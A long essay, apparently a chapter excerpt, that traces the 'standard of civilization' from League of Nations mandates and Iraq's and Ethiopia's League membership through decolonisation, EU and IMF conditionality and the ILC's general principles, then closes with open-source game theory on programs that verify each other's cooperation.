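The Permanent Mandates Commission, a panel of about ten experts, examined the annual reports in Geneva and questioned a representative of each mandatory. Most of its members came from countries that held no mandates, and several were former colonial governors. In its June 1931 report (League of Nations, 1931), for example, the Commission noted that the death rate among one group of miners in South West Africa remained high. It also asked Australia whether New Guinea's villages suffered when so many men left for the plantations and mines. It requested more information on both subjects in the next annual reports, which the mandatories would write.

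The Commission did not visit the territories or hear the inhabitants in person. Inhabitants could send petitions, but only through the government they were complaining about, which added its own comments. In 1931 the Commission considered eight petitions from Kurds who feared what would happen when British protection ended. It recommended telling them that the League would defend their rights with "all the greater zeal" if it believed they were loyal to Iraq, whose government they wanted protection from.

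The Commission could only advise the League's Council, where the largest mandatory powers had permanent seats. In 1922 the Bondelswarts, a Nama people in South West Africa, resisted South African officials after a steep tax on dogs added to their grievances. South African forces bombed them from the air and killed more than a hundred people. A delegate from Haiti raised the killings in the League's Assembly, and the Commission criticized South Africa's conduct. South Africa kept the mandate, and no official stood trial.

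### The five conditions of 1931

The Covenant did not explain how a mandate would end. The question became urgent in November 1929, when Britain announced that it would support Iraq's admission to the League in 1932. The Council asked the Commission for general conditions, and in June 1931 it proposed five:

1. The territory needed a settled government and an administration that could keep essential services running. This is close to the organized bureaucracy on Gong's list.
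2. It had to be able to maintain its territorial integrity and independence. Gong's list mentions only some capacity for self-defence. Luxembourg, a League member since 1920, could not have met the 1931 version.
3. It had to keep the peace throughout its whole territory. The United States had applied a similar test to Cuba, and Westlake had asked whether a government could control the people in its country.
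4. It needed enough money for the normal work of government. Nineteenth-century lawyers seldom listed this separately, although foreign creditors in Egypt had cared about little else.
5. It had to have laws and courts that would give "equal and regular justice to all". Gong's list has almost the same requirement.

The Commission left out polygamy and other customs that had offended Europeans. It also left out permanent diplomacy, which the mandatory power had been conducting on the territory's behalf.

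The Commission then required guarantees from the new state, which restored much of the older standard. The state had to protect foreigners' interests in court, let missionaries work freely, and honour debts and concessions from the mandate period. In the Near East it also had to accept the old Ottoman capitulations, including consular courts, unless the League and the powers concerned approved another arrangement. A country could therefore prove that its courts gave equal justice to everyone and still have to exempt foreigners from them. The new state also had to protect racial, linguistic and religious minorities, a newer demand that the League had not made of Britain or France.

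An Iraqi minister could read a published list of requirements in advance, which China and Japan had never had. But he could not know how strictly the League would apply them, because the Commission also wanted to see a "spirit of civic responsibility", which nobody could measure, and the Council insisted on a separate investigation of each territory.

### Did Iraq pass?

In its special report to the League that November, the Commission admitted that it had not had a chance to observe Iraq's administration at first hand. It worked from British reports, British answers to its questions, and petitions with British comments attached.

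The Commission had "no information which would justify a contrary opinion", so it accepted that Iraq had a settled government and could keep public order. It found that Iraq could not defend itself against a foreign attack, but would be safe once it had the League's guarantees and an alliance with Britain. Iraq therefore met this condition for independence with help it would receive only after independence. The Commission considered the country's finances sound but would not judge a system whose credit and currency were untested. It approved the courts on the understanding that foreigners would keep at least their existing safeguards, including foreign judges.

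The British representative had told the Commission that Britain would bear the "moral responsibility" if Iraq proved unworthy of confidence. The Commission wrote that it could not have considered ending the mandate without this promise. Iraq joined the League on 3 October 1932, the only one of fourteen mandated territories to become independent under League supervision.

The historian Susan Pedersen attributes the result mainly to a bargain between Britain and Iraqi nationalists. According to *Getting Out of Iraq in 1932*, the Wilson Center's announcement of a lecture by her, Britain kept important economic concessions and military rights and escaped the League's irritating scrutiny. A 1930 treaty also let Britain keep air bases in Iraq. The Commission called some of the terms unusual but found that they "did not explicitly infringe" Iraq's independence.

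The Mandates Commission went through the conditions one by one rather than openly waiving them, but it let Britain, which wanted to end its mandate, supply nearly all the evidence. It found Iraq ready without visiting the country. Five years earlier, in 1926, the commission on extraterritoriality had visited China's courts and prisons and found the country unready. The powers stood to lose privileges if China was judged ready, whereas Britain had secured what it most wanted before Iraq was assessed.

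### The killing of the Assyrians

Many of Iraq's Assyrians were Christian refugees from Turkey, and Britain had recruited them as soldiers to guard its air bases and help put down Arab and Kurdish revolts. As independence approached, their patriarch asked the League for a self-governing district, but the Council refused. In July 1933 several hundred armed Assyrians crossed into French-ruled Syria, and when many returned, they fought with Iraqi troops at the border. The army and local tribesmen then attacked Assyrian villages. On 11 August, soldiers at Simele killed about three hundred people, nearly all of them unarmed men. Estimates of the total dead range from about six hundred to several thousand.

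Iraq had promised the League in 1932 that it would protect its minorities, and any member of the Council could have taken a dispute over that promise to the Permanent Court in The Hague, but none did. Britain, despite its moral responsibility, argued against an international inquiry. The Council set up a committee to find the Assyrians a home outside Iraq, and several thousand eventually settled in Syria.

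The five conditions mostly measured whether a government was strong enough to rule. Iraq's army was strong enough to carry out a massacre, so the killings did not show that Iraq had failed the test. History Today's *Creating Iraq's Military State* describes how that army became a tool of internal repression. The general who commanded it in the north in 1933 overthrew the government three years later. Keeping the mandate would not necessarily have made Iraqis safer, since the British air force had bombed villages there throughout the 1920s. A better reason to delay independence was that minorities still lacked protection they could rely on, as Kurdish and Assyrian petitioners had been telling the League.

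### Ethiopia's admission on a promise

Ethiopia had never been a mandate, so it had to satisfy only the rules for admission. These required a state to be "fully self-governing" and to show that it sincerely intended to keep its international obligations. A League committee also asked applicants whether they had a stable government and settled frontiers. Gong regarded this questionnaire as the old standard written down. Donaldson's *The League of Nations, Ethiopia, and the Making of States* points out that the questionnaire asked less about a country's internal government than nineteenth-century lawyers had.

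Ethiopia was still a doubtful candidate. Its provincial governors had considerable independence, and slave raiders crossed into British territory. The British foreign secretary worried privately that if the League admitted Ethiopia, it would have no grounds left for excluding anybody. Others thought Ethiopia's failings were a reason to admit it. In July 1923 a British member of parliament asked whether the government would propose Ethiopia for membership so that the League could press it to end slavery (Hansard, 1923).

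The Assembly admitted Ethiopia unanimously that September, after Ethiopia signed a declaration, reprinted in Hansard, that committed it to existing treaties on slavery and the arms trade. Ethiopia also agreed to give the Council any information it asked for and to "take into consideration" its recommendations. In Donaldson's view, the League implicitly waived its criteria and treated admission as a way to build a state rather than as proof that one already existed.

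Donaldson also reports two other readings. Becker Lorca sees an imperfect move from a cultural standard to a more neutral test of statehood, while Rose Parfitt emphasizes that the special promises marked Ethiopia as inferior. Both are partly right, because Ethiopia got a full vote, but Italy could later accuse it of breaking a promise that Italy had never had to make.

The League held Iraq to a stricter standard than some of its own members. Ethiopia could hardly have met the 1931 conditions, which required order throughout the territory. India was not self-governing at all, but was a founding member because it had signed the peace treaty as part of the British Empire. As with Hyderabad and Siam, a people's standing depended a good deal on who had been conquered and by whom.

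### Italy's case for invasion

In December 1934 Italian and Ethiopian troops fought at the wells of Walwal, which Ethiopia said were about a hundred kilometres inside its border. *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936), from Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs, reproduces the League's account of the dispute. Ethiopia asked for arbitration under a 1928 treaty between the two countries. Italy at first refused and demanded an apology, compensation and a salute to its flag. While the League discussed the matter, Italy shipped troops to East Africa.

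In September 1935 Italy gave the League a long memorandum arguing that Ethiopia was barbarous, had not kept its promises about slavery, and did not deserve to be a member alongside civilized nations. Italy had voted to admit Ethiopia twelve years earlier. The argument had some support in Britain, where Sir William Davison asked in parliament whether Ethiopia had forfeited its rights as a member. The foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, answered that as far as he knew the Ethiopian government was doing its utmost to abolish slavery, and that any complaint should go to the League. Slavery was wrong, and Ethiopia had been slow to end it, but the declaration of 1923 did not allow another member to invade.

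A League committee proposed a settlement that would have put foreign advisers in charge of reforming Ethiopia's police, finances and other services. The Trinidadian writer C. L. R. James (1935) pointed out that each branch would have a "principal adviser" from the League, with a League delegate above them all. He saw this as disguised imperial control. Ethiopia was willing to negotiate on the plan, but Italy rejected it and invaded on 3 October.

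### What was membership worth?

Within days, on 7 October, the League's Council found that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. Three days later the Assembly agreed, with Italy, Austria and Hungary dissenting. Members stopped selling arms and lending money to Italy and banned Italian imports. They kept selling it oil, although a committee of experts studied an oil embargo. In December Britain and France proposed giving Italy much of Ethiopia's territory, but withdrew the proposal after a public outcry.

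Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians, although Italy had ratified a treaty against poison gas in 1928. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions that summer. By the end of 1938, Britain and France had recognized the conquest. The League never required Italy to requalify as a civilized state.

Membership did give Ethiopia a legal standing that the Zulus and Asante had not had. Fifty governments had declared the invasion unlawful, and Emperor Haile Selassie could address the Assembly in June 1936 as the head of a member state. Donaldson suggests that condemning the League's failure from within the League may have helped Ethiopia re-emerge after the Second World War. But British and Ethiopian forces drove the Italians out in 1941, when Italy was at war with Britain, so the change in alliances probably mattered more.

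### Publicity or control

Pedersen argues more broadly that the League changed empires by making them explain themselves. It had no army and could not dismiss a mandatory power, but imperial officials had to defend in Geneva what they had done in Damascus or Windhoek, and newspapers reported their answers. A Times Higher Education review of her 2015 book, *The Guardians*, quotes her view that the process made "imperial governance more burdensome". Shenk, introducing an interview with her in *Booked*, writes that League officials helped destroy the order they had set out to protect.

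Anghie draws nearly the opposite lesson. In his view, the mandates gave international officials detailed knowledge of non-European societies and a reason to reorganize them, above all economically. A people under a mandate could then become sovereign while foreigners still controlled its main resources.

The League's records contain some good evidence for his view. In 1931 the Commission examined agreements that let the Iraq Petroleum Company build a pipeline across Palestine, Syria and Lebanon. Some members doubted that the terms divided the benefits fairly between the company and the territories, but the Commission found no conflict with the mandates. The guarantees it drew up that same month would have protected such concessions after independence.

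Pedersen's evidence is strongest where a government cared about the League's opinion. The Commission repeatedly objected when South Africa claimed sovereignty over South West Africa, and South Africa did not formally annex it. But publicity did not stop France from shelling Damascus and killing hundreds of people during a revolt in 1925. Japan left the League in the 1930s and kept its islands.

The two views are fairly compatible, at least in the case of Iraq. Scrutiny made the mandate tiresome for Britain, as Pedersen argues, and Britain escaped it by granting independence on terms that preserved much of its influence, as Anghie would expect. British troops invaded Iraq in 1941 to remove a hostile government, yet the League of Nations' *Resolution on Mandates* (1946) recalled the League's part in bringing the country to "complete independence".

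### Was the sacred trust enforceable?

After the League dissolved, the United Nations placed most of the remaining mandates under a trusteeship system with stronger supervision, including visits to the territories. South Africa refused to place South West Africa under it. The International Court of Justice advised in 1950 that the mandate still applied and that South Africa had to accept United Nations supervision. South Africa ignored the opinion, which was not binding, and extended apartheid to the territory.

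In 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, as former League members, sued South Africa at the International Court of Justice for a binding judgment on its mandate over South West Africa. The court agreed in 1962 to hear the case but dismissed it in 1966, when the judges split seven to seven and the president cast the deciding vote. The majority reasoned that individual League members had never had a legal right to enforce a mandatory's duties towards the inhabitants. Only the League could hold the mandatory to account, and the League no longer existed. The majority also held that the "sacred trust" was a moral ideal that created no legal duties beyond those written into the mandate.

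Gong accepted this reading, and Prott, in *The Standard of 'Civilization'*, thinks the early history supports him. But she objects that a concept's history alone cannot settle its legal meaning, and she recommends the dissent by the American judge Philip Jessup, who thought such constitutional terms had to develop over time. The inhabitants could not sue, because only states may bring cases before the court. If other states could not sue for them, nobody could go to court to enforce the trust on their behalf. In 1971 the court took a view closer to Jessup's and advised that South Africa's presence in Namibia was illegal. Namibia became independent in 1990.

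### Resolution 1514

Trusteeship, like the mandates, offered independence to peoples who were ready for it. Linklater (2013), in *Civilizations and International Society*, writes that most people at the time expected colonies in Africa, Asia and the Pacific to need many decades, if not centuries, to become ready. But in 1949 the United Nations decided that Somalia, a former Italian colony, would become independent after ten years of trusteeship under Italy. Somalis knew the date in advance and did not have to persuade Italy that they were ready. They became independent in 1960.

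That December the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514 by 89 votes to none. Britain, France, the United States, Portugal, South Africa and four other states abstained. The resolution declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". The declaration rejected the basic premise of Article 22 and removed the last formal support for the standard of civilization.

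Preparation for self-government did matter. When Belgium left the Congo in June 1960, fewer than thirty Congolese had university degrees, and within two weeks the army had mutinied and a province had seceded. But Belgium had trained almost no Congolese for senior posts in more than fifty years of rule. If independence had depended on readiness, Belgium could have prolonged its rule by continuing to neglect education.

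The resolution gave "all peoples" the right to self-determination but also condemned any attempt to break up an existing country. The Kurds who had petitioned the League in 1931 could therefore invoke that right against a colonial power, but not against Iraq.

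## Do human rights and governance conditions revive the standard?

After 1960, colonies no longer had to prove they were ready for independence. But by the 1990s, governments and international organizations were attaching new conditions to recognition, membership, loans and trade. The conditions mostly concerned human rights, elections, courts and markets. Several scholars thought this practice, known as conditionality, resembled the old standard of civilization.

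### Who thinks the standard has returned?

The American political scientist Jack Donnelly (1998) argues in *Human Rights* that internationally recognized human rights have become "very much like" a new standard of civilization, and he means this as a defence of human rights against sceptics. In his view, nineteenth-century lawyers were wrong about what made a country civilized but right that a government's standing should depend partly on how it behaves. The new standard also protects different people. A British consul in Shanghai looked after British subjects, whereas human rights protect Chinese citizens from their own government.

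Fidler agrees that the standard is back but says states, international organizations and campaigning groups use it to "impose a liberal, globalized civilization on the world". He thinks international lawyers are again redesigning other people's societies, often without realizing it. Part of his argument is that capitulations opened local markets and made local traders compete with foreigners who had the advantage of Western commercial law, which gave some Chinese businessmen a reason to lobby for similar law at home. According to E-International Relations, Fidler sees today's equivalents in economic reform programmes, "good governance" and tests of democratic legitimacy, and believes they reach deeper into a society than the old standard did.

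Human rights are harder than consular courts to dismiss as a Western imposition. Lebanese, Chinese and Indian delegates helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948 with no votes against. Most of Africa was still under colonial rule and had no say. But in 1966 the General Assembly, which by then included many former colonies, unanimously adopted two binding treaties on the same rights.

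In *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept*, Buzan traces the idea through international relations theory. He treats its return as open to debate, with environmental protection as another candidate for a new standard. He finds the old phrase "refreshingly frank", presumably because it makes clear that some states are judging others.

Other critics see the old hierarchy in the terms "failed state" and "rogue state". In 1992 two American writers, Gerald Helman and Steven Ratner, proposed that the United Nations take over the government of failed states. They compared this to the guardianship that domestic law provides for people who cannot manage their own affairs, a comparison Lorimer had also used. The legal scholar Ruth Gordon objected in 1997 that such plans would bring back colonial rule. Somalia had lost its central government in 1991, so "failed state" was a fair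 description of it, but whether foreigners should govern Somalis was a separate question. "Rogue state" was a looser label, which American officials used in the 1990s for hostile governments such as those of Iraq, Iran and North Korea.

### The recognition guidelines of 1991

In December 1991 the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia were both breaking up, and the twelve members of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had to decide which of the new states to recognize. Their foreign ministers met in Brussels on 16 December. The European Community's *Declaration on the 'Guidelines on the Recognition of New States'* (1991) affirmed that they were ready to recognize new states, subject to normal international practice and political realities. The conditions appear in summary in *European Community and U.S. Recognition Yugoslav Republics*. A new state had to:

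- respect the United Nations Charter and two European agreements, especially on the rule of law, democracy and human rights;
- guarantee the rights of ethnic groups and minorities;
- accept that borders could change only peacefully and by agreement;
- accept existing commitments on disarmament, nuclear weapons and regional security;
- commit itself to settling disputes with its neighbours, and questions left over from the old state, by agreement or arbitration.

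Unlike the Montevideo criteria, the 1991 guidelines set conditions on how a new state would govern. Candidates could at least read them in advance. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 17 December 1991* (1991) shows that Belgium, France and Britain sent the text to the UN for circulation to other governments.

In the *Declaration on Yugoslavia* (1991), the European Community's ministers gave Yugoslavia's republics a week to apply for recognition and promised to recognize every republic that met the conditions from 15 January 1992. They sent the applications to a commission of five senior judges from Community countries, led by the Frenchman Robert Badinter.

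The judges reported on 11 January that Slovenia and Macedonia met the conditions. Croatia had not yet written all the required protections for minorities into its law, which mattered because it was at war with many of its own Serbs. The judges thought Bosnia should first hold a referendum. Four days later the Community recognized Slovenia and Croatia but not Macedonia.

Germany had announced before Christmas, without waiting for the judges, that it would recognize Croatia. Greece, a Community member, feared that Macedonia's name, which is also the name of a region in northern Greece, implied a claim to its territory. Macedonia had amended its constitution to rule out such a claim, and the judges found that the name did not imply one. Most Community members still waited until December 1993 to recognize Macedonia.

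The German government argued that recognition would help to stop the war in Croatia. The condition on minorities still applied after recognition, and the judges found that Croatia broadly complied once it changed its law in May 1992. But the Community had already recognised Croatia when its own judges said it fell short, because Germany, a powerful member, favoured it. Macedonia met the conditions, according to the same judges, and the Community withheld recognition because Greece objected.

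The Community also treated Russia differently from its neighbours, although that is easier to defend. In a statement reproduced by the Luxembourg research centre CVCE (1997), the Community and its members accepted Russia as the state that would exercise the Soviet Union's international rights and obligations, while the other republics had to give assurances that they would meet the guidelines. Accepting Russia on these terms did not make its minorities any safer, but some state had to take over the Soviet Union's treaties and its seat on the Security Council, and Russia had accepted those commitments.

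### The Copenhagen criteria

The European Community set out its conditions for new members at a summit in Copenhagen in June 1993. A candidate had to have stable institutions that guaranteed democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It needed a working market economy that could withstand competition within the Union, and it had to be able to take on the obligations of membership, which meant adopting many thousands of pages of existing law. The leaders said they would also consider whether the Union could absorb new members, which was largely outside a candidate's control.

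E-International Relations points out that this list closely resembles the old standard. Gong's five requirements also included basic rights, a working government and reliable courts. But the procedure was different, because the European Commission, the Union's executive, has published regular reports on each candidate, so governments such as Slovakia's and Turkey's could see which requirements they had not yet met.

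Slovakia shows the procedure working well. In 1997 the Commission found that Slovakia's government was disregarding its own constitution and the rights of the opposition, and the Union left the country out of the first group of former communist candidates to begin negotiations. Slovak voters removed that government the following year, and the country caught up with its neighbours and joined the Union with them in 2004. A Chinese government could not have ended the consular courts by winning an election and fixing a published list of faults.

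Macedonia fared worse. The Commission first recommended opening negotiations with it in 2009, but Greece blocked them because it objected to the country's name. The country became North Macedonia in 2019. France then blocked the negotiations because it wanted to change how the Union admitted members, and Bulgaria blocked them in 2020 over the history of the Macedonian language and nation. In 2022 the Union agreed to start, but North Macedonia would have to add Bulgarians to the peoples named in its constitution before the negotiations could go much further. None of these reasons for delay was in the Copenhagen criteria, unless one reads the protection of minorities very broadly.

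### Conditions on aid, loans and trade

Richer countries have also used money to press for reform. At the December 1991 meeting that produced the recognition guidelines, the foreign ministers ordered a study of human rights in China and agreed that there would be no new aid projects there in the meantime, as a written answer in Hansard (1991) records. China could still trade with the Community and did not need recognition.

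Indonesia had less room to refuse. Its currency collapsed in the Asian financial crisis of 1997, and it turned to the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments that cannot pay their foreign bills. In January 1998 President Suharto signed a list of reforms that went well beyond the budget. He agreed to end a monopoly on cloves and tax privileges for a national car, both of which benefited his son. A photograph showed the Fund's director, Michel Camdessus, standing over him with folded arms. Many Indonesians saw it as a picture of colonial submission, though probably few of them regretted the end of the clove monopoly.

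Conditions on trade are often more exact. The European Union cuts its tariffs further for some poorer countries if they ratify and carry out 27 international conventions, mainly on human rights, labour and the environment. In 2010 it withdrew these cuts from Sri Lanka after investigators found that the country had not carried out three human rights treaties. Sri Lanka regained them in 2017, under a new government.

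### Four questions about an admission rule

Nearly every organization has conditions for joining, so having conditions cannot be enough to make a rule like the old standard. Four questions help to separate a fair admission rule from one that serves mainly to keep outsiders down:

1. Did the applicant choose to apply?
2. Do the members meet the same rule?
3. Who judges?
4. What happens to those who stay out?

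#### Did the applicant choose to apply?

Countries choose whether to apply to the European Union. Norwegians voted against joining in 1972 and again in 1994, and no country used force to reverse their decision. In the nineteenth century, Britain fought China until it accepted British terms, though China had not asked to join the family of nations.

A newly formed country had less choice. Macedonia could hardly do without recognition, since it needed other governments' agreement to join the United Nations or borrow from the World Bank. Indonesia asked for its loan, but only when it was running out of alternatives. Britain was in a similar position in 1976, when it borrowed from the Fund and had to cut public spending. The Fund's conditions therefore fall on countries that need the money, including Western ones.

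#### Do the members meet the same rule?

Under the old standard, the United States could break a treaty with China and still keep its consular courts there. Members now face more scrutiny. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that French police had tortured Ahmed Selmouni, a Dutch and Moroccan citizen arrested on drug charges, and France had to pay him compensation. In the nineteenth century no international court could have ruled against France in such a case. The Council of Europe, which the court belongs to, expelled Russia in March 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

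Candidates still have to prove things that members do not. The European Union expects them to protect minorities, but France, a member, has never signed the Council of Europe's convention on national minorities because it holds that the French people cannot be divided into groups. Expelling or suspending a member is also much harder than keeping a candidate out. The European Parliament began proceedings against Hungary in 2018 over threats to its courts and press. Four years later the country still had its vote, although the Union had frozen about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funding.

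The United Nations reviews every country's human rights record by the same procedure, with other governments asking the questions. This is far more equal than anything Lorimer proposed, but it depends on governments attending, and the United States did not attend its own review in November 2025.

#### Who judges?

Existing members still decide in most of these cases. The European Commission can find that a candidate qualifies, but every member government has a veto. The Badinter commission was more independent than any body that had examined China or Japan, but the Community overrode it within a week. At the International Monetary Fund, a country's votes depend largely on the size of its economy. The United States has about a sixth of the votes, which is enough to block the most important decisions, though not an ordinary loan.

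Lenders can reasonably set terms for their own money, and members of a union that share a budget and a court have good reason to be cautious about newcomers. But that does not explain why Bulgaria should decide how Macedonians describe the origins of their language.

#### What happens to those who stay out?

Norway stayed outside the European Union and kept control of its courts, tariffs and fisheries. It pays for access to the European market and adopts many European rules without a vote on them, but it could give up that arrangement. Macedonia suffered more from being outside, especially when Greece closed the border to its trade in 1994, but it continued to govern itself. Since UN General Assembly Resolution 1514, no state can lawfully annex a country on the grounds that its institutions are inadequate.

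The United States had called Iraq a rogue state for years, and in 2003 it invaded, mainly on the ground that Iraq had forbidden weapons, which it turned out not to have. The occupation authority opened most of the economy to foreign ownership and exempted foreign contractors from Iraqi courts for what they did under their contracts. The exemption resembled the nineteenth-century arrangement under which Edmund Hornby, the British judge at Constantinople, tried British subjects in place of the Ottoman courts. In September 2007 guards from the American company Blackwater shot and killed 17 civilians in a Baghdad square. Iraq could not try the guards. An American court convicted four of them in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

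The answers differ so much that "the new standard of civilization" is probably too broad a name. Joining the European Union resembles the old standard mainly because existing members judge the applicants, while the occupation of Iraq resembled it on all four questions. Emergency loans fall somewhere between. Fidler is right that modern conditions reach further into a country's domestic life than the capitulations did, but rules that reach further can also help more people. The reforms asked of Slovakia gave its opposition parties fairer treatment, which a Slovak could want whether or not the EU approved.

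### "Civilized nations" in 2026

The International Court of Justice may still apply the general principles of "civilized nations" under Article 38 of its Statute. These are principles found in many countries' legal systems, such as the rule that nobody should judge their own case. Courts use them mainly where treaties and custom don't cover the question.

The International Law Commission, a body of experts that drafts texts on international law for the United Nations, has been working on a replacement. Under the second draft conclusion in its *General principles of law* (2025), a general principle must be "recognized by the community of nations". According to Oyarzábal (2025), the chair of the drafting committee, in *General principles of law*, the phrase comes from the 1966 treaty on civil and political rights, and using it removes an "anachronistic" term. The committee also considered "international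 community", "community of States" and "principal legal systems of the world".

Nobody seems to have defended "civilized". In the 2025 debate at the International Law Commission, one member called it "highly inappropriate". Brazil, in comments published by the United Nations, agreed that the old phrase was outdated but preferred "community of States", because "community of nations" might let international organizations help to create the principles. Governments have argued more about the draft's idea that such principles can arise within international law itself, without coming from national legal systems. Weinem (2026), in *Can International Law Form Its Own General Principles?*, reports that several governments object to it.

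The Commission adopted the new text on 27 April 2026 and finished its commentary on 27 July, according to the International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026). The General Assembly's legal committee began debating the Commission's report on 26 October, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). But the Commission cannot change the Statute, because an amendment needs the support of two thirds of the United Nations' members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The word "civilized" will therefore stay in the Statute, and judges will continue to ignore it.

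The more useful change may be in how lawyers look for these principles. The Commission wants them to compare as wide and representative a range of national legal systems as possible. Surveying only France, Germany and England would no longer be enough, regardless of what a lawyer called the other countries.

### Restraint in the war in Ukraine

Schwarzenberger, who had called the word "civilized" in Article 38 embarrassing, thought the standard of civilization was still useful in the laws of war. He sorted these laws by how they settle the conflict between humanity and military need. Some forbid cruelty that has no military purpose, so an army loses nothing by obeying them. Others make it give up a real advantage, and others are compromises between humanity and military need. The last group allows exceptions whenever military need is pressing, and he thought these rules did little more than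 disguise the fact that force had won. Chas applies this account to the literature on arms control since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Chas compares the revulsion against landmines and cluster munitions (which scatter small bombs over a wide area) to a taboo. She sets aside the history of "civilization" as a test for admitting states, but that use of the word is hard to separate from hers. Schwarzenberger noted that civilized states had long fought without limits against peoples they considered barbarians. In February 2022 an American television reporter in Kyiv called the city "relatively civilized, relatively European", unlike Iraq or Afghanistan, and soon apologized.

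The war has also shown how much the taboo depends on what an enemy does. Russia used cluster munitions from the start, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023. Russia, the United States and Ukraine had never joined the 2008 treaty that bans them, but Lithuania had, and it left in March 2025. Finland joined the ban on anti-personnel landmines in 2012 and destroyed about a million of them. Russia, which has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Finland, never joined. In January 2026 Finland left the treaty so that it could lay mines again.

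## How could AI systems verify one another's commitments?

Finland gave up its ban on landmines partly because it could not be sure that Russia would not use them. A government can read its neighbour's treaties and watch its border, but it cannot know in advance what the neighbour will decide. A computer program can sometimes predict what another program will do by reading its code. Open-source game theory studies how players act when they can read each other's code, and it underlies the argument that AI systems might keep peace among themselves by means humans cannot use.

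### Why promises fail

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows one player's points.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a typical prisoner's dilemma, if the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 point for defecting and none for cooperating. Defecting scores higher either way, so two players who care only about points both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because a player still scores higher by breaking the promise. They need a verifiable commitment, which lets each player check in advance that the other will keep its promise.

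### A program that trusts only its own copy

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a computer program that chooses the player's action. Because a program is text as well as instructions, each program can read the other. His example program cooperates if the other player's program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Later writers call it CliqueBot.

If both players hand in CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player switches to another program, the texts differ, CliqueBot defects, and that player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues note in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that the economists J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had described the same program earlier.

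Tennenholtz also proved more generally that programs in this game can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least the 1 point it could secure alone. Some of these outcomes are very unequal. Suppose one program always cooperates and the other cooperates only 40 per cent of the time, and each defects if the other player submits a different program. The first player averages 1.2 points and the second 4.2, but the first would get no more than 1 by refusing. Programs that read each other's code can therefore sustain an unfair agreement, and an unequal treaty could be a program equilibrium too.

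CliqueBot's main weakness is that it compares programs by their text rather than their behaviour. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a copy with one extra comment in its code. The copy behaves identically, but the original defects against it. This test is stricter than anything Europeans asked of Japan, which could write its own civil code as long as foreign governments accepted the result. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to split into cliques that defect against one another.

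### Proof in place of copying

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that responded to other programs based on what they would do. Their FairBot reads its opponent's code and looks for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A sound proof system cannot prove false statements, so FairBot never cooperates with a player that defects against it. It can also cooperate with programs whose code is quite different from its own.

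The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report that audiences totalling about 100 computer science students and academics discussed a version of this question. Around 95 per cent guessed that the search for a proof would run out and both programs would defect.

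In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take the statement "both programs will cooperate".
2. If a proof of this statement exists, each program will find it and cooperate. So if the statement is provable, it is true.
3. The proof system can establish step 2 for itself, simply by examining the two programs.
4. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement.
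5. So a proof that both will cooperate exists. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The fourth step looks circular. Löb's method, as Critch and colleagues sketch it, uses a sentence that refers to itself: "If the programs can verify this sentence, they will cooperate." Suppose they can verify it. Then they can also verify that they have done so and conclude that they will cooperate, which makes them cooperate. This is what the sentence claims, so this reasoning proves the sentence, and the programs therefore cooperate.

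Real programs cannot search forever, so Critch and colleagues limit the search to proofs below a certain length. Their program defects unless it finds a proof that the other player will cooperate, and it cooperates with its own copy once the limit is high enough. They also studied the opposite rule, cooperating unless there is a proof that the other player will defect. Two programs that follow this rule defect against each other, even though it looks friendlier, because Löb's argument works just as well for the statement "both programs will defect".

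The lenient program does even worse against the strict one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that the strict program defects while the lenient one cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length. The two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped throughout, so they must make opposite moves. Since the strict program never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects, so it gets 5 points and the lenient program gets nothing.

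Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, that deliberately exploits players who cooperate with everybody. Before cooperating, it also looks for proof that its opponent would defect against a player who always defects. Such unconditional cooperators fail this test and get a payoff of 0. Barasz and colleagues defend the design by comparing them to a cold virus, since few people feel they owe a virus a favour for not making them sicker, but the comparison is less persuasive when the cooperator is a person.

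### A player the program cannot read

Critch and colleagues note that the strict program cooperates only if it can verify that its opponent will cooperate. An opponent that would cooperate, but whose code is too tangled to analyse, therefore gets no cooperation in return. Having a decision process that others can read and predict is sometimes called computational legibility.

In a hypothetical example, the strict program meets a newcomer who cooperates with anyone who will cooperate in return. The newcomer can read the program, but the program cannot read the newcomer. The program searches up to its limit, finds no proof that the newcomer will cooperate, and defects. The newcomer predicts this and defects too. Each gets 1 point instead of the 3 it would have got if the program had been able to read the newcomer. After a hundred such meetings, each is 200 points worse off.

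This exclusion does not require hostility. The program has no rule against newcomers and gains nothing by turning this one away, but the line of code that protects it from cheats also shuts out an honest player that cannot prove its honesty. Britain, by contrast, benefited from finding Chinese courts unready, because it kept a privilege for as long as that was its verdict.

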